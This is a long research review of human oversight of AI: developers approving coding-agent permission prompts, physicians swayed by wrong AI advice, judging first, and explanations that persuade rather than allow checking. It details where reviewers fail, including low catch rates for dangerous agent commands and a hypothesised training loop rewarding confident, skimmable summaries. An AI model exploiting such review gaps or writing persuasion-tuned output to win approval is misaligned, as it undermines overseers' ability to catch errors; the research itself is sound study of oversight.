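In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), university researchers Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read prompts carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Most respondents (76.6%) said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully than other requests. These reports of careful reading are hard to reconcile with the paid testers' catch rate of 13.6%. Respondents may overestimate their own diligence, or they may be more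 careful with their own code than paid testers are with someone else's.

Users who approve everything automatically can still be supervising the agent. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that, in Anthropic's usage data from early 2026, the share of sessions in which users did this rose from about 20% to over 40% as they gained experience. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have switched from approving steps in advance to watching for trouble. Interrupting works for a bad edit that they can undo, but it comes too late if the agent has already deleted a database.

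### Commands and plans

Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of single permission requests. In plan mode, the agent studies the task, writes out what it intends to do and normally waits for approval before it edits anything. The difference in rejection rates suggests that people review better when they have fewer, larger things to review. A developer with four minutes can spend them all on one plan or spend 2.4 seconds on each of 100 commands. She can also compare the plan with what she asked for, whereas a single command may make sense only as part of a sequence she hasn't followed.

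The rejection rates don't prove this, because plans and commands differ in how often they deserve rejection. A plan involves many choices that reasonable developers might disagree about, such as which library to use, while most commands are routine. If 39% of plans and 3% of commands needed changes, reviewers who were equally attentive to both would produce these figures. Many rejections of plans may also be ordinary revisions, because the option for turning down a plan in Anthropic's software, "No, keep planning", lets the user say what to change. Some developers presumably choose plan mode because they want to discuss the approach. A fair test would put the same dangerous step into a plan and into a single permission prompt, and compare how often people catch it.

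Giving a person a larger decision than a permission prompt does not guarantee that they will make it independently. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts did a statistical analysis with Claude Code. The researchers randomly assigned which option the agent favoured, and the analysts chose that option 86% of the time. Such questions often have more than one reasonable answer, so the analysts were not necessarily wrong, but their decisions depended heavily on which option the agent recommended.

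### When reviewers expect bad requests

People did much better in two other studies. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. The 34 participants who reviewed each action individually blocked 59.6% of the overreach and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required. They spent about eight seconds per action.

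*Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analysed 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approved or blocked an agent's commands under time pressure. The average player caught about two thirds of the threats. Only 20.8% of players caught every threat while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

Bad requests made up 39% of the actions in Yan's study and about 34% in the game, whose players knew they were looking for threats. Anthropic's testers saw one in a session, without warning. Yan's prompts also described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved. The studies differ in too many ways to show which of these differences mattered most, but Anthropic's test is closer to what a working developer faces because the bad command was rare and unannounced.

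Yan also tested whether people do better if they set rules in advance. A second group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They blocked overreaching actions about 20 percentage points less often than the group that decided on every action individually. Few overreaching actions went ahead because of the rules themselves. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead did so because a participant approved them when asked.

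### Asking less often

An agent that asks for permission more often can be less safe if reviewing each request depletes the reviewer's attention. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion with a mathematical model, not an experiment on people, and treats attention as a limited resource to use where it does the most good.

Anthropic's two catch rates can illustrate how reviewing fewer commands could stop more of the dangerous ones, if one assumes that the whole drop comes from the number of prompts. Suppose a filter sends a reviewer only one command in ten, including 60% of the dangerous ones. If she is fresh and catches 17% of the dangerous commands she sees, she will stop about 10% of all dangerous commands. If she has to review every command and her catch rate falls to 5%, she will stop half as many. Both results are poor, so the prompts need to be easier to judge as well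 as fewer.

A sandbox, a walled-off environment that limits the damage an agent can do, reduces how often the agent needs to ask for permission. The survey of approval designs cites Anthropic's figure that sandboxing cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%. Anthropic still advises developers to personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the systems that customers are using). This is consistent with its case against routine prompts, since high-stakes changes are fewer and give the developer more reason to concentrate. The experiment did not measure how well people review these changes.

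### Whether agents wear down their reviewers

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the design of current agents itself erodes human oversight, or in their words, "oversight degrades the overseer". A developer has to supervise the agent while pursuing her own goal. To judge one step, she must keep track of the plan, the earlier actions and the possible consequences, while the agent produces text faster than she can read it. She falls back on shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. As she does less of the work herself, she also loses the skill needed to spot mistakes, which extends Bainbridge's argument about industrial operators.

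Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If a company treats approvals as a sign of success when it trains the next model, and tired reviewers approve whatever sounds confident, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim. Reviewers then have even less reason to look closely. This can happen without anyone intending it, but they present it as a risk and do not measure it.

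Anthropic's experiment supports the first part of the argument, that people approve prompts without real scrutiny. It covers single sessions, so it can't show whether skills decline over months. For evidence of that decline, Mitchell and colleagues rely on research into other kinds of automation, developers' own accounts and early findings such as reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. They consider the objection that users will adapt, as they did to search engines, and reply that a search engine returns results to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise. This is a good reason to think that overseeing an agent is harder, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt. The experienced users who interrupt more often may already be adapting.

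Mitchell and colleagues first advise developers of agents to use the reviewer's attention sparingly. The agent would act freely within set limits and finish a logical unit of work. Software would then check whatever needs no judgment before the agent showed the reviewer all its changes together. At consequential steps, the agent would slow the reviewer down, for example by asking what assumption her approval rests on. Employers would enforce breaks, rotate reviewers and have them regularly do the work without AI. They could also plant known errors in the agent's output and watch for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a measure can lose its value once people work to satisfy it.

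These proposals come from research on other systems, and the paper does not test them on coding agents. Some also depend on others. For example, an extra question at every prompt would make approval fatigue worse, so it makes sense only after most routine prompts have been removed. The hardest proposal to adopt may be that the reviewer should not benefit from approving the output. In a coding assistant, the person who answers the prompt is usually the one who wants the task finished, and a developer working alone has no colleague to ask.

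## Physicians given wrong advice: does judging first help?

A physician can often make a diagnosis herself, so a hospital can ask her to record her judgment before she sees the AI's recommendation and let her revise it afterwards. The hope is that a wrong recommendation will conflict with the judgment she recorded. This is one form of cognitive forcing, the name for designs that make a reviewer think first. Other forms impose a short wait before the advice appears, or show it only when she asks for it.

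The idea became prominent in AI research through an experiment, *To trust or to think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) reports that people in that experiment who had to decide first accepted fewer wrong recommendations than people who saw the advice from the start. Those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more. An experiment on physicians, published in November 2026, found no such benefit.

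### An AI that keeps getting worse

For *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) recruited 11 experienced physicians, 19 residents and 18 final-year medical students. Each of the 48 listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified them as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI verdict. They also saw each sound as a graph and could replay it as often as they liked.

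Half of the physicians saw the AI's classification before they heard the recording. The other half listened first, gave their own classification and rated their confidence in it. They then saw the AI's classification and could listen again and change their answer.

The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests, but they had edited its verdicts by hand to control how often it was right. The recordings came in four blocks of ten, and the AI was right on nine in the first block, six in the second, five in the third and none in the last. In the last block the researchers also paired each sound with the graph of a different recording, as a further clue that the system had broken down.

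Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. They were more accurate than the AI in each of the last three blocks, so they corrected some of its errors. But in those blocks they were less accurate than the group that judged first was in its initial, unaided classifications, which did not get significantly worse over the session.

In the last block, the AI was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so accuracy equals the share of AI errors that participants caught. Those who saw the AI's verdict first caught 65% of the errors, while the ones who judged first caught 52%, about the rate expected from guessing.

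This is weak evidence that judging first does harm. The pattern across the four blocks differed significantly between the groups, but with only 24 people per group, the 12.5-point gap in the last block has a margin of error of about 14 points, based on the published spread of scores. The result is better evidence that judging first has no large benefit, at least for this task.

After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 (37.5%) said they had noticed the decline.

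### Why people gave up right answers

The group that judged first must have abandoned many correct classifications, because its final accuracy was lower than its initial accuracy. Cognitive forcing had led people to make independent judgments, but they then did not keep them.

Schlicker and colleagues suggest that participants doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. In the group that judged first, confidence in the initial classification had dropped significantly by the third block, although accuracy had not. Trust in the AI did not drop significantly until the fourth block. Someone who keeps disagreeing with a system advertised as 96% accurate may well conclude that she is wrong.

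The researchers call this interpretation tentative, and the difference is mainly in timing. By the last block, trust in the AI and confidence in the final answer had both fallen by just under 0.4 points on a five-point scale, a small loss of trust given that the AI had been wrong ten times in a row.

The disagreements between physicians and the AI were a clear sign that its advice was wrong. Suppose a physician is right 80% of the time on her own, and her errors are unrelated to the AI's. She would disagree with an AI that is 90% accurate on about 26 recordings in 100, and with an AI that is always wrong on about 80 in 100. One physician may not notice the increase, but software that records first judgments could count disagreements across a whole department. Schlicker and colleagues similarly argue that hospitals and developers are better placed than a busy physician to detect this kind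 of failure.

The experiment has several limits. More than a third of participants were students, although experience made no difference to the results. Participants did a single subtask, without a patient or other test results to consult. Real systems rarely fail so quickly or so completely, and a milder fault might be less harmful or harder to notice. The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness may have affected the results. The AI's accuracy and the graphs failed together in the last block, so it is impossible to tell which caused the result.

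### Experience and training

Other experiments also show physicians following wrong advice, but their results differ on how much experience protects them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI suggested a category for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were right, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

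*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller study in which nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in the brain's arteries) on the same 20 scans with and without AI. The table shows what happened in both studies when the AI was wrong.

| Experience | Mammograms rated correctly, right advice | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong advice | Brain scans rated unremarkable, no AI | The same scans with a false AI finding |
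|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Even very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half the mammograms correctly when the advice was wrong. However, Dratsch and colleagues compared wrong advice with correct advice rather than with no advice, so part of the drop in accuracy comes from losing useful help. The aneurysm study compared wrong advice with no advice, and its most experienced readers did not change their ratings. But the study had only nine readers, so this result depends on very few people.

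In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) points out that the AI advice in the mammogram study was wrong far more often than advice from systems in clinical use. The study shows that radiologists can be misled, but not how often this happens in practice.

Wrong AI advice can also mislead physicians who have been taught about AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in the summer of 2025. The 44 participants, all physicians in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% in each group did, according to NEJM Clinician.

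For half the physicians, the researchers planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Across all six cases, this group named the right diagnosis as its top choice 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the group with unaltered advice. If the errors had no effect on the three cases with sound advice, this group's accuracy on the other three was only about 62%.

Every participant had taken the 20-hour course, so the trial cannot show whether the training helped. But the wrong advice still had a large effect, even though participants had about twelve minutes per case and were free to ignore the AI.

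### Is the problem specific to AI?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information from any source has this effect. A mistaken referral letter may also mislead a physician, and nobody would call that automation bias. An experiment by Gaube and colleagues, described by Sánchez, offers some support for their objection. Physicians received the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and their diagnostic accuracy fell by a similar amount under both labels.

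If the objection is right, the cause would be how people use advice when they are unsure, and warning physicians about AI's failings may not address it. It would also matter more whether physicians make their own judgment before seeing the advice, since judging first gives some protection from any adviser's influence.

But the objection does not make a physician's approval a better safeguard. A hospital that relies on physicians to stop wrong recommendations needs to know how often they do, whatever the psychological cause. An AI system can also repeat the same fault in every ward that uses it, while a mistaken colleague usually affects fewer patients.

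### What changes when the advice comes second

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Columbia University and elsewhere, directly compared judging before and after seeing an AI's suggestion. In the study, 153 primary care physicians diagnosed skin conditions from photographs, and 623 members of the public tried to tell melanoma from harmless moles. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two orders. Both groups answered twice to keep the effort equal, and people who saw the suggestion first gave their second answer with it hidden.

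When the AI was wrong, both physicians and the public did worse if they had seen its suggestion first. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Columbia DBMI's own account of the study, reports that physicians deferred especially strongly when they read a language model's explanation before making their own judgment.

The photographs were hard to diagnose. Without AI, the physicians' top diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time, and the AI raised this by 21.5 percentage points. Judging first can protect a correct diagnosis only if the physician would have made one without AI, which was rare here.

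In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (2026), Dong Yan (who did not write the permission study) randomly assigned 160 trainee teachers to judge classroom problems before or after reading AI recommendations, half of which were misleading. When the advice was misleading, the odds of a correct answer were 1.9 times as high for those who judged first. For example, that would raise the share of correct answers from 40% to about 56%.

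When the advice was sound, the odds of a correct answer were 18% lower for physicians who judged first. This difference could easily be due to chance, but the study was too small to rule out a real reduction. People may stick with their first answer even when the AI correctly contradicts it.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested whether physicians do better when they see an AI's view before or after giving their own. The trial used 70 physicians and a version of GPT-4 that had not been altered to make mistakes. Physicians scored 85% when the AI gave its view first and 82% when they gave theirs first, but the trial was too small to distinguish this difference from chance. Physicians who saw the AI's view first did significantly better on final diagnoses and next steps, by 8.9 points, so being influenced by advice helps when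 the advice is mostly good.

In their trial, physicians who judged first then entered their answers into the AI, which was supposed to analyse the case independently. In a sample of these cases, the AI's list contained all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. The AI appears to have anchored on the physician's answer, so its agreement was poor evidence that the physician was right. A system meant to give a second opinion should produce its own diagnoses before it receives the physician's.

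A variant tested on face matching shows the AI's advice only when it contradicts the person's judgment. According to *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, wrong advice contradicted participants in 74% of cases, and they kept their correct answer in 84% of those, which implies that they caught about 62% of the wrong advice. Right advice contradicted them in only 11% of cases, but they kept their wrong answer in 41% of those. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly from when the advice was always shown. The variant could still save reviewers some reading, because they see no advice when they and the AI agree.

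### Working against the clock

None of these experiments shows whether judging first still helps when time is short. Swaroop and colleagues tested this with logic puzzles in which people applied a set of rules to choose a medicine for a sick alien. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, and a second-best or wrong one otherwise. In their main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, some with a timer set to a recommended 60 seconds per puzzle. The table gives the results for those who always saw the advice first or always judged first. Overreliance here means giving the AI's answer when it was not the best one.

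| | Overreliance | Seconds per puzzle | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No timer, advice first | 41% | 76 | 77% |
| No timer, judging first | 36% | 79 | 79% |
| Timer, advice first | 59% | 41 | 74% |
| Timer, judging first | 44% | 55 | 76% |

Without a timer, it made no significant difference whether people judged before or after seeing the advice. A timer made people who saw the advice first much more likely to accept poor recommendations, and judging first prevented most of that increase. Judging first took 14 seconds longer per puzzle and did not significantly improve accuracy. Rejecting a poor recommendation improves accuracy only if the person then finds a better answer.

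In an earlier experiment by the same team, 159 people alternated between timed and untimed sessions, and overreliance did not rise significantly under time pressure. One reason may be that people who had worked against the timer kept rushing in later untimed sessions. If that also happens on a ward, physicians may not return to careful checking when a shift is quiet.

Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, show that time pressure still affects people who judge first. Their 302 participants decided whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and always gave a first judgment before seeing the AI's advice, which was wrong half the time. A 30-second limit for earning a bonus lowered their accuracy and made them worse at telling good advice from bad. They took about 20 seconds per review with the limit and 30 without it, so they rushed more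 than they had to. One participant admitted to going with the AI's decision on the timed reviews.

When participants lost 80 cents for each wrong answer, they spent 40% longer on their first judgment, but their accuracy barely changed. Without help, people judge these reviews correctly only about 55% of the time, so participants had little knowledge to draw on when they took more care.

The effect of time pressure may also depend on which step it shortens. Swaroop and colleagues cite a study by Cao and others in which less time for the first judgment did not consistently make people rely more on the AI. Less time to reconsider after seeing the advice usually made them rely on it less. So if a hospital asks physicians for a first judgment and then gives them five seconds to revise it, they may ignore good advice.

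### When a first judgment is worth its minutes

The benefit of judging first depends on how often the advice is wrong. In the timed puzzles, judging first cut overreliance by 15 percentage points. Because 40% of the recommendations were poor, it stopped people from accepting about 6 poor recommendations per 100 puzzles. It also added 14 seconds per puzzle, or about 23 minutes per 100 puzzles, which is roughly four minutes for each mistake prevented. If only 4% of recommendations were poor and the other figures stayed the same, preventing each mistake would take nearly 40 minutes.

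That could still be worthwhile for a decision that might cause a stroke, but making people less likely to use sound advice would matter more. Suppose judging first also made people reject an extra 2% of sound recommendations. If 4% of the advice were wrong, they would reject about three more sound recommendations for each bad one they stopped. Asking for a first judgment on every item is therefore hard to justify when the AI is nearly always right and its errors are easy to correct.

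Judging first makes more sense for cases that are difficult for the AI but manageable for the reviewer. Swaroop and colleagues found a similar pattern among the half of their participants who relied most on the AI. On hard puzzles under time pressure, judging first raised this group's accuracy from 55% to 70%. On easy puzzles it only slowed them down, and the less reliant half did about as well either way. A person's tendency to over-rely was fairly stable during the session, so software could in principle ask only over-reliant people to judge first. That analysis was exploratory, and nobody has shown that this approach would work with physicians.

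The duty doctor has four minutes, and making a full independent judgment about dabigatran would require reading the whole file, which takes twenty. Before the recommendation appears, she could instead look up the kidney clearance and record whether she would continue the drug. This takes perhaps a minute, but it tests only the lab value.

The doctor also needs a way to settle a disagreement with the AI. The heart-sound participants could replay the recording but had no other evidence to consult, and many gave in to the AI. If the doctor has written "continue" and the AI recommends "stop", she should recheck the lab record or call the pharmacist rather than decide based on whether she or the AI is more likely to be right.

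## Explanations that help checking and explanations that persuade

A physician who disagrees with an AI needs a way to find out which answer is right. An explanation of the AI's advice is one option, but in most early experiments, explanations left overreliance unchanged or made it worse. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) suspected that those explanations took too much work to check, since people have little reason to check an explanation if doing so takes as much effort as the task itself. They tested this in five studies with 731 people.

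### Five experiments with mazes

Participants saw a maze with four exits and had to say which one they could reach from the start. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone in a pilot (83.5%). Some participants also saw the AI's route through the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route always went through a wall.

| Study | People | What the researchers varied | Result |
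|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | Maze size, with or without a highlighted route | The route reduced overreliance only in the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares) |
| 2 | 340, half of them from study 1 | A highlighted route or the same route in words ("left, up, right...") | Overreliance was lower with the highlighted route |
| 3 | 286, all but 31 from studies 1 and 2 | How obvious the AI's error was | Overreliance fell to zero when the route turned blue after crossing a wall |
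| 4 | 114 | A bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents per correct maze | Overreliance was lower with the larger bonus |
| 5 | 76 | Maze size, and highlighted or written routes | People gave up more pay to get a route in harder mazes, and more for a highlighted route than a written one |

Vasconcelos and colleagues chose small mazes that everyone in a pre-test had solved, so a highlighted route saved little work. In the largest mazes, tracing the route was much easier than searching for a way out, and participants who saw it got more answers right. The researchers had expected the route to reduce overreliance in medium-sized mazes too, but found no clear effect.

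The written route contained the same information as the highlighted one, but people who got it relied on wrong suggestions about as much as people who got no route. Matching each word to a step in the maze apparently took enough work to cancel the benefit.

The zero in the third study comes from only 15 people, who each saw about three wrong suggestions. Few real systems could copy that design. Software that can detect an illegal step and colour it blue could withhold the suggestion instead.

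The mazes also suited explanations unusually well because every wrong answer had a visible flaw. Vasconcelos and colleagues chose these perfect explanations deliberately and acknowledge that real systems don't provide them.

### When a check is worth its cost

Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is partly a choice. People weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain from it. They describe this in words, but a simple formula captures the idea. A person checks a recommendation when

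p × d × L > c,

where p is the chance that the recommendation is wrong, d is the chance that the check would reveal the error, L is the loss she would avoid and c is the cost of checking.

Suppose 5% of recommendations are wrong, a check catches 60% of the errors, and each error costs $100. The expected benefit of a check is 0.05 × 0.6 × $100 = $3, so the reviewer will skip a check that costs $4 of her time and do one that costs $2. An explanation that cuts the cost from $4 to $2 therefore leads her to check. An explanation that makes errors easier to spot can do the same. If it raises the share she catches to 90%, the expected benefit rises to $4.50, which is enough to justify the $4 check.

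However, the reviewer decides whether to check based on her own estimate of p, so an explanation that makes checking easier can also make it seem unnecessary. If a fluent explanation convinces her that only 2% of the recommendations are wrong, the benefit she expects from checking falls to 1.2, and she skips even the quick check.

The formula also implies that people will check less as AI improves. When 5% of recommendations are wrong, a check that costs 2 is worthwhile if an error costs more than 67. When 1% are wrong, the error has to cost more than 333. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research that similarly concludes that an employer has to pay much more to keep people vigilant as errors become rarer, and might rationally prefer a less reliable system that keeps them engaged.

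The account fits some results from other experiments. In Haduong and Smith's hotel-review experiment, penalties raised L, but accuracy barely changed because d stayed low.

The formula is less useful for explaining why so few medical students in the prescribing experiment looked up the drugs that the alerts had missed. Perhaps they thought errors were very rare, or found looking things up more tedious than it seems. But almost any behaviour fits the formula if we can choose a person's beliefs afterwards, so a real test has to measure or vary those beliefs, as the maze studies did with effort and pay.

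### Do only checkable explanations help?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues more generally that explanations improve joint decisions only to the extent that they let a person verify the AI's answer. Improvement here means complementary performance, in which the person and the AI together do better than either would alone.

Their argument starts with someone who cannot verify the AI's advice. She can always accept it, which gives her the AI's accuracy, or always ignore it, which leaves her with her own. Neither option makes her more accurate than the better of her and the AI. If she can verify the advice, she can accept the right answers and work on the rest herself. For example, if the AI is right only 10% of the time, she is right 80% of the time, and she can always tell when the AI is right, her accuracy rises to 82%, which is the AI's 10% plus 80% of the remaining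 90%.

Fok and Weld argue that most explanations don't let a person check the AI's answer. The most common kind shows which words or numbers most influenced the AI, and whether that helps depends on the question. If the question is where Einstein was born, a highlighted sentence from a trusted source that names Ulm is enough to check the answer. If the question is whether a film review is positive, the AI may highlight praise for the special effects in a review that ends by calling the film terrible, so the reader has to read the whole review to check the answer.

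Their last premise is that, for many tasks, no explanation makes the answer easy to verify. For example, nobody can confirm today whether a defendant will commit another crime next year.

The first step of the argument is too strict. Someone who can't verify a particular answer may still know when the AI tends to fail. Fok and Weld themselves give the example of experienced photographers, who trust a camera's automatic exposure except in snow. These photographers can do better than either the camera alone or their own unaided settings, without any explanation. Verification is therefore only one way to achieve complementary performance, though this doesn't refute the claim about explanations.

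An explanation can also expose a bad answer even when it doesn't let a person fully check the answer. If an AI diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a spot outside the lung, a radiologist has good reason to distrust it. Fok and Weld accept this but think such cases are rare, because an AI often makes mistakes for believable reasons. The AI can also be right despite a bad explanation, and the radiologist may then reject a correct diagnosis.

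Their evidence is a table of 29 results from earlier studies:

| Did the explanation allow verification? | Did person and AI together beat both alone? | Results |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 21 |
| No | Yes, but also without the explanation | 3 |
| Yes | Yes | 5 |

The pattern has no exceptions, which is impressive but also a reason for caution, because the results were already public when Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification. Some of their decisions are debatable. For example, they classify written arguments about long texts as not verifiable in one study but as verifiable in another, where the explanations were interactive. Interactivity may well justify the different classification, but the test would be stronger if people who had not seen the results classified the explanations.

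The maze results also show that a checkable explanation is not enough unless it saves work. A highlighted route was just as easy to verify in the small mazes, but it did not reduce overreliance there because participants could easily solve those mazes themselves. This fits with Fok and Weld, who expect explanations to help by reducing the work of verification.

They also make a prediction that nobody seems to have tested. Suppose a maze has three exits and the question is which is nearest. They expect that showing people the shortest route to one exit would not help, but that showing the shortest routes to all three would, because people could compare them. People would still have to trust that the AI had found the shortest route to each exit.

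Fok and Weld also conclude that an explanation for a single decision does not have to describe how the AI reached its answer. If the screen shows the hospital's rule and a kidney clearance of 29, the duty doctor can check the case for stopping dabigatran even if the model relied on something else. Developers who want to find faults in the model still need an accurate account of how it works.

### Reasons for rejecting a proposal

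The mazes had a right answer that anyone could recognise, but *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) studied a task where the answer is often a matter of opinion. The researchers worked with MIT Solve, which runs funding competitions for projects with a social purpose. The 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions about which of 48 health equity proposals should go forward. They worked without AI help, with a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, or with a recommendation and a written rationale.

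Evaluators who had AI advice were 19% more likely to agree with the AI, especially when it recommended rejection. They made better decisions than people working alone, whether or not the AI gave a rationale. Adding a rationale made people follow the AI more often but did not improve their decisions.

*The Narrative AI Advantage?*, an earlier working paper on the same experiment, reports that on subjective criteria, evaluators followed the AI 12 percentage points more often when it came with a rationale. These were the criteria where they had the least to check the rationale against. On objective criteria, which concern facts that an evaluator can look up, the rationale made no significant difference. Experts were as susceptible as the other evaluators.

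Lane and colleagues also recorded mouse clicks. When the AI recommended rejecting a proposal on objective grounds, evaluators who clicked more were more likely to overrule it, particularly if the AI gave a rationale. The rationale may have given them something to investigate, but it may also be that people who already doubted the recommendation clicked more.

Lane and colleagues cautiously report some evidence that the rationales led people to reject more unconventional proposals with high potential. An organisation would struggle to notice such errors, because a project it turns down may never get the chance to succeed. In the Foster School of Business's *AI in the Driver's Seat?*, Boussioux recommends using AI for the objective criteria so that people have more time for the nuanced ones.

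### Explanations for right and wrong diagnoses

Medical questions usually have a right answer, so researchers can measure the benefits and harms of explanations separately. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave 257 medical students in Wuhan 15 written cases each. For each case, the students divided 100% among five possible answers, saw advice from ChatGPT and then revised their percentages. They earned more when they put more weight on the correct answer. The advice was right in 73% of cases, and the researchers randomly assigned who saw an explanation with it.

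The table shows the average percentage that students finally gave to the correct answer.

| | Advice without explanation | Advice with explanation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 87.4% | 93.7% | +6.3 points |
| AI wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% | −4.9 points |

An undated version of the paper, *AI Transparency Paradox*, reports a smaller gain of 4.3 points and a smaller loss of 4.6. Both versions report an overall gain of a little over 3 points. The figures in the table give that total, but the undated version's figures would give only about 2, so the table is probably more reliable.

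On average, explanations helped. If the two effects were the same for other systems, explanations would raise average accuracy unless the AI was wrong more than 56% of the time, so a company that tests only average accuracy would almost always include them. But if the reviewer's job is to stop bad advice, the cases that matter are those where the AI was wrong, and in those cases explanations reduced the weight on the correct answer by a third.

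The overall gain also seems to come from following the AI more rather than checking it better. In a first round without advice, the students answered 61.7% of questions correctly, so they could improve a lot by following an AI that was right 73% of the time. Even the best group averaged 72.1%, slightly below the AI alone. By Fok and Weld's standard, the explanations did not produce complementary performance.

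Khanna and colleagues also estimated how accurate each student believed the AI to be, based on how far the advice moved the student's percentages. When the AI was right, students treated it as 84% accurate without an explanation and 88% accurate with one. When it was wrong, the figures were 76% and 79%. Explanations raised trust by a similar amount in both cases, as one would expect if they were about equally convincing whether the advice was right or wrong.

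All the students gave a first judgment before they saw the advice, but this did not stop wrong advice from swaying them. Among those whose first choice was correct, an average of 35.7% kept it when the wrong advice came without an explanation, but only 21.3% did when it came with one.

Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, found an even worse trade-off among 111 less experienced medical students. Misleading explanations made their diagnoses less accurate, while correct ones did not significantly improve them compared with no explanation.

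Expertise may offer some protection against persuasive but wrong explanations. In the dermatology study by Xu and colleagues, explanations from a language model raised the public's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. According to Columbia DBMI, physicians' accuracy held steady even when bad advice had a convincing rationale, although the order in which they saw the advice still mattered. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that clinicians did best with the prediction alone, and that participants often found vague rationales more convincing.

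Making the explanation more accurate does not necessarily solve the problem. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students each examined 80 chest X-rays with AI advice that came with a text explanation, an image explanation, both or neither. Text explanations led to overreliance. Explanations improved performance when they were accurate and the advice was right, or when they were flawed and the advice was wrong. Accurate explanations for wrong advice misled people into agreeing with it. For example, an AI might correctly describe a shadow on the lung and then name the wrong disease.

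### Persuasive and well-written explanations

Two papers from May 2026 examined whether the quality of an explanation's writing matters. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict either whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Participants saw a table of facts and GPT-4o's prediction. Most also saw an explanation that the model wrote in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

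Accuracy did not differ significantly between any of the groups in Marusich and colleagues' study, including the one that saw only the prediction, although the researchers had expected persuasive explanations to lower it. Explanations made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. An exploratory analysis suggested that the more persuasive explanations slowed people down and made them worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

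Any explanation would have been of limited help with this task. Facts such as study time and parents' education don't determine whether a student passes, so nobody could use the table to prove a prediction right or wrong. An explanation could only give reasons to think the prediction was likely.

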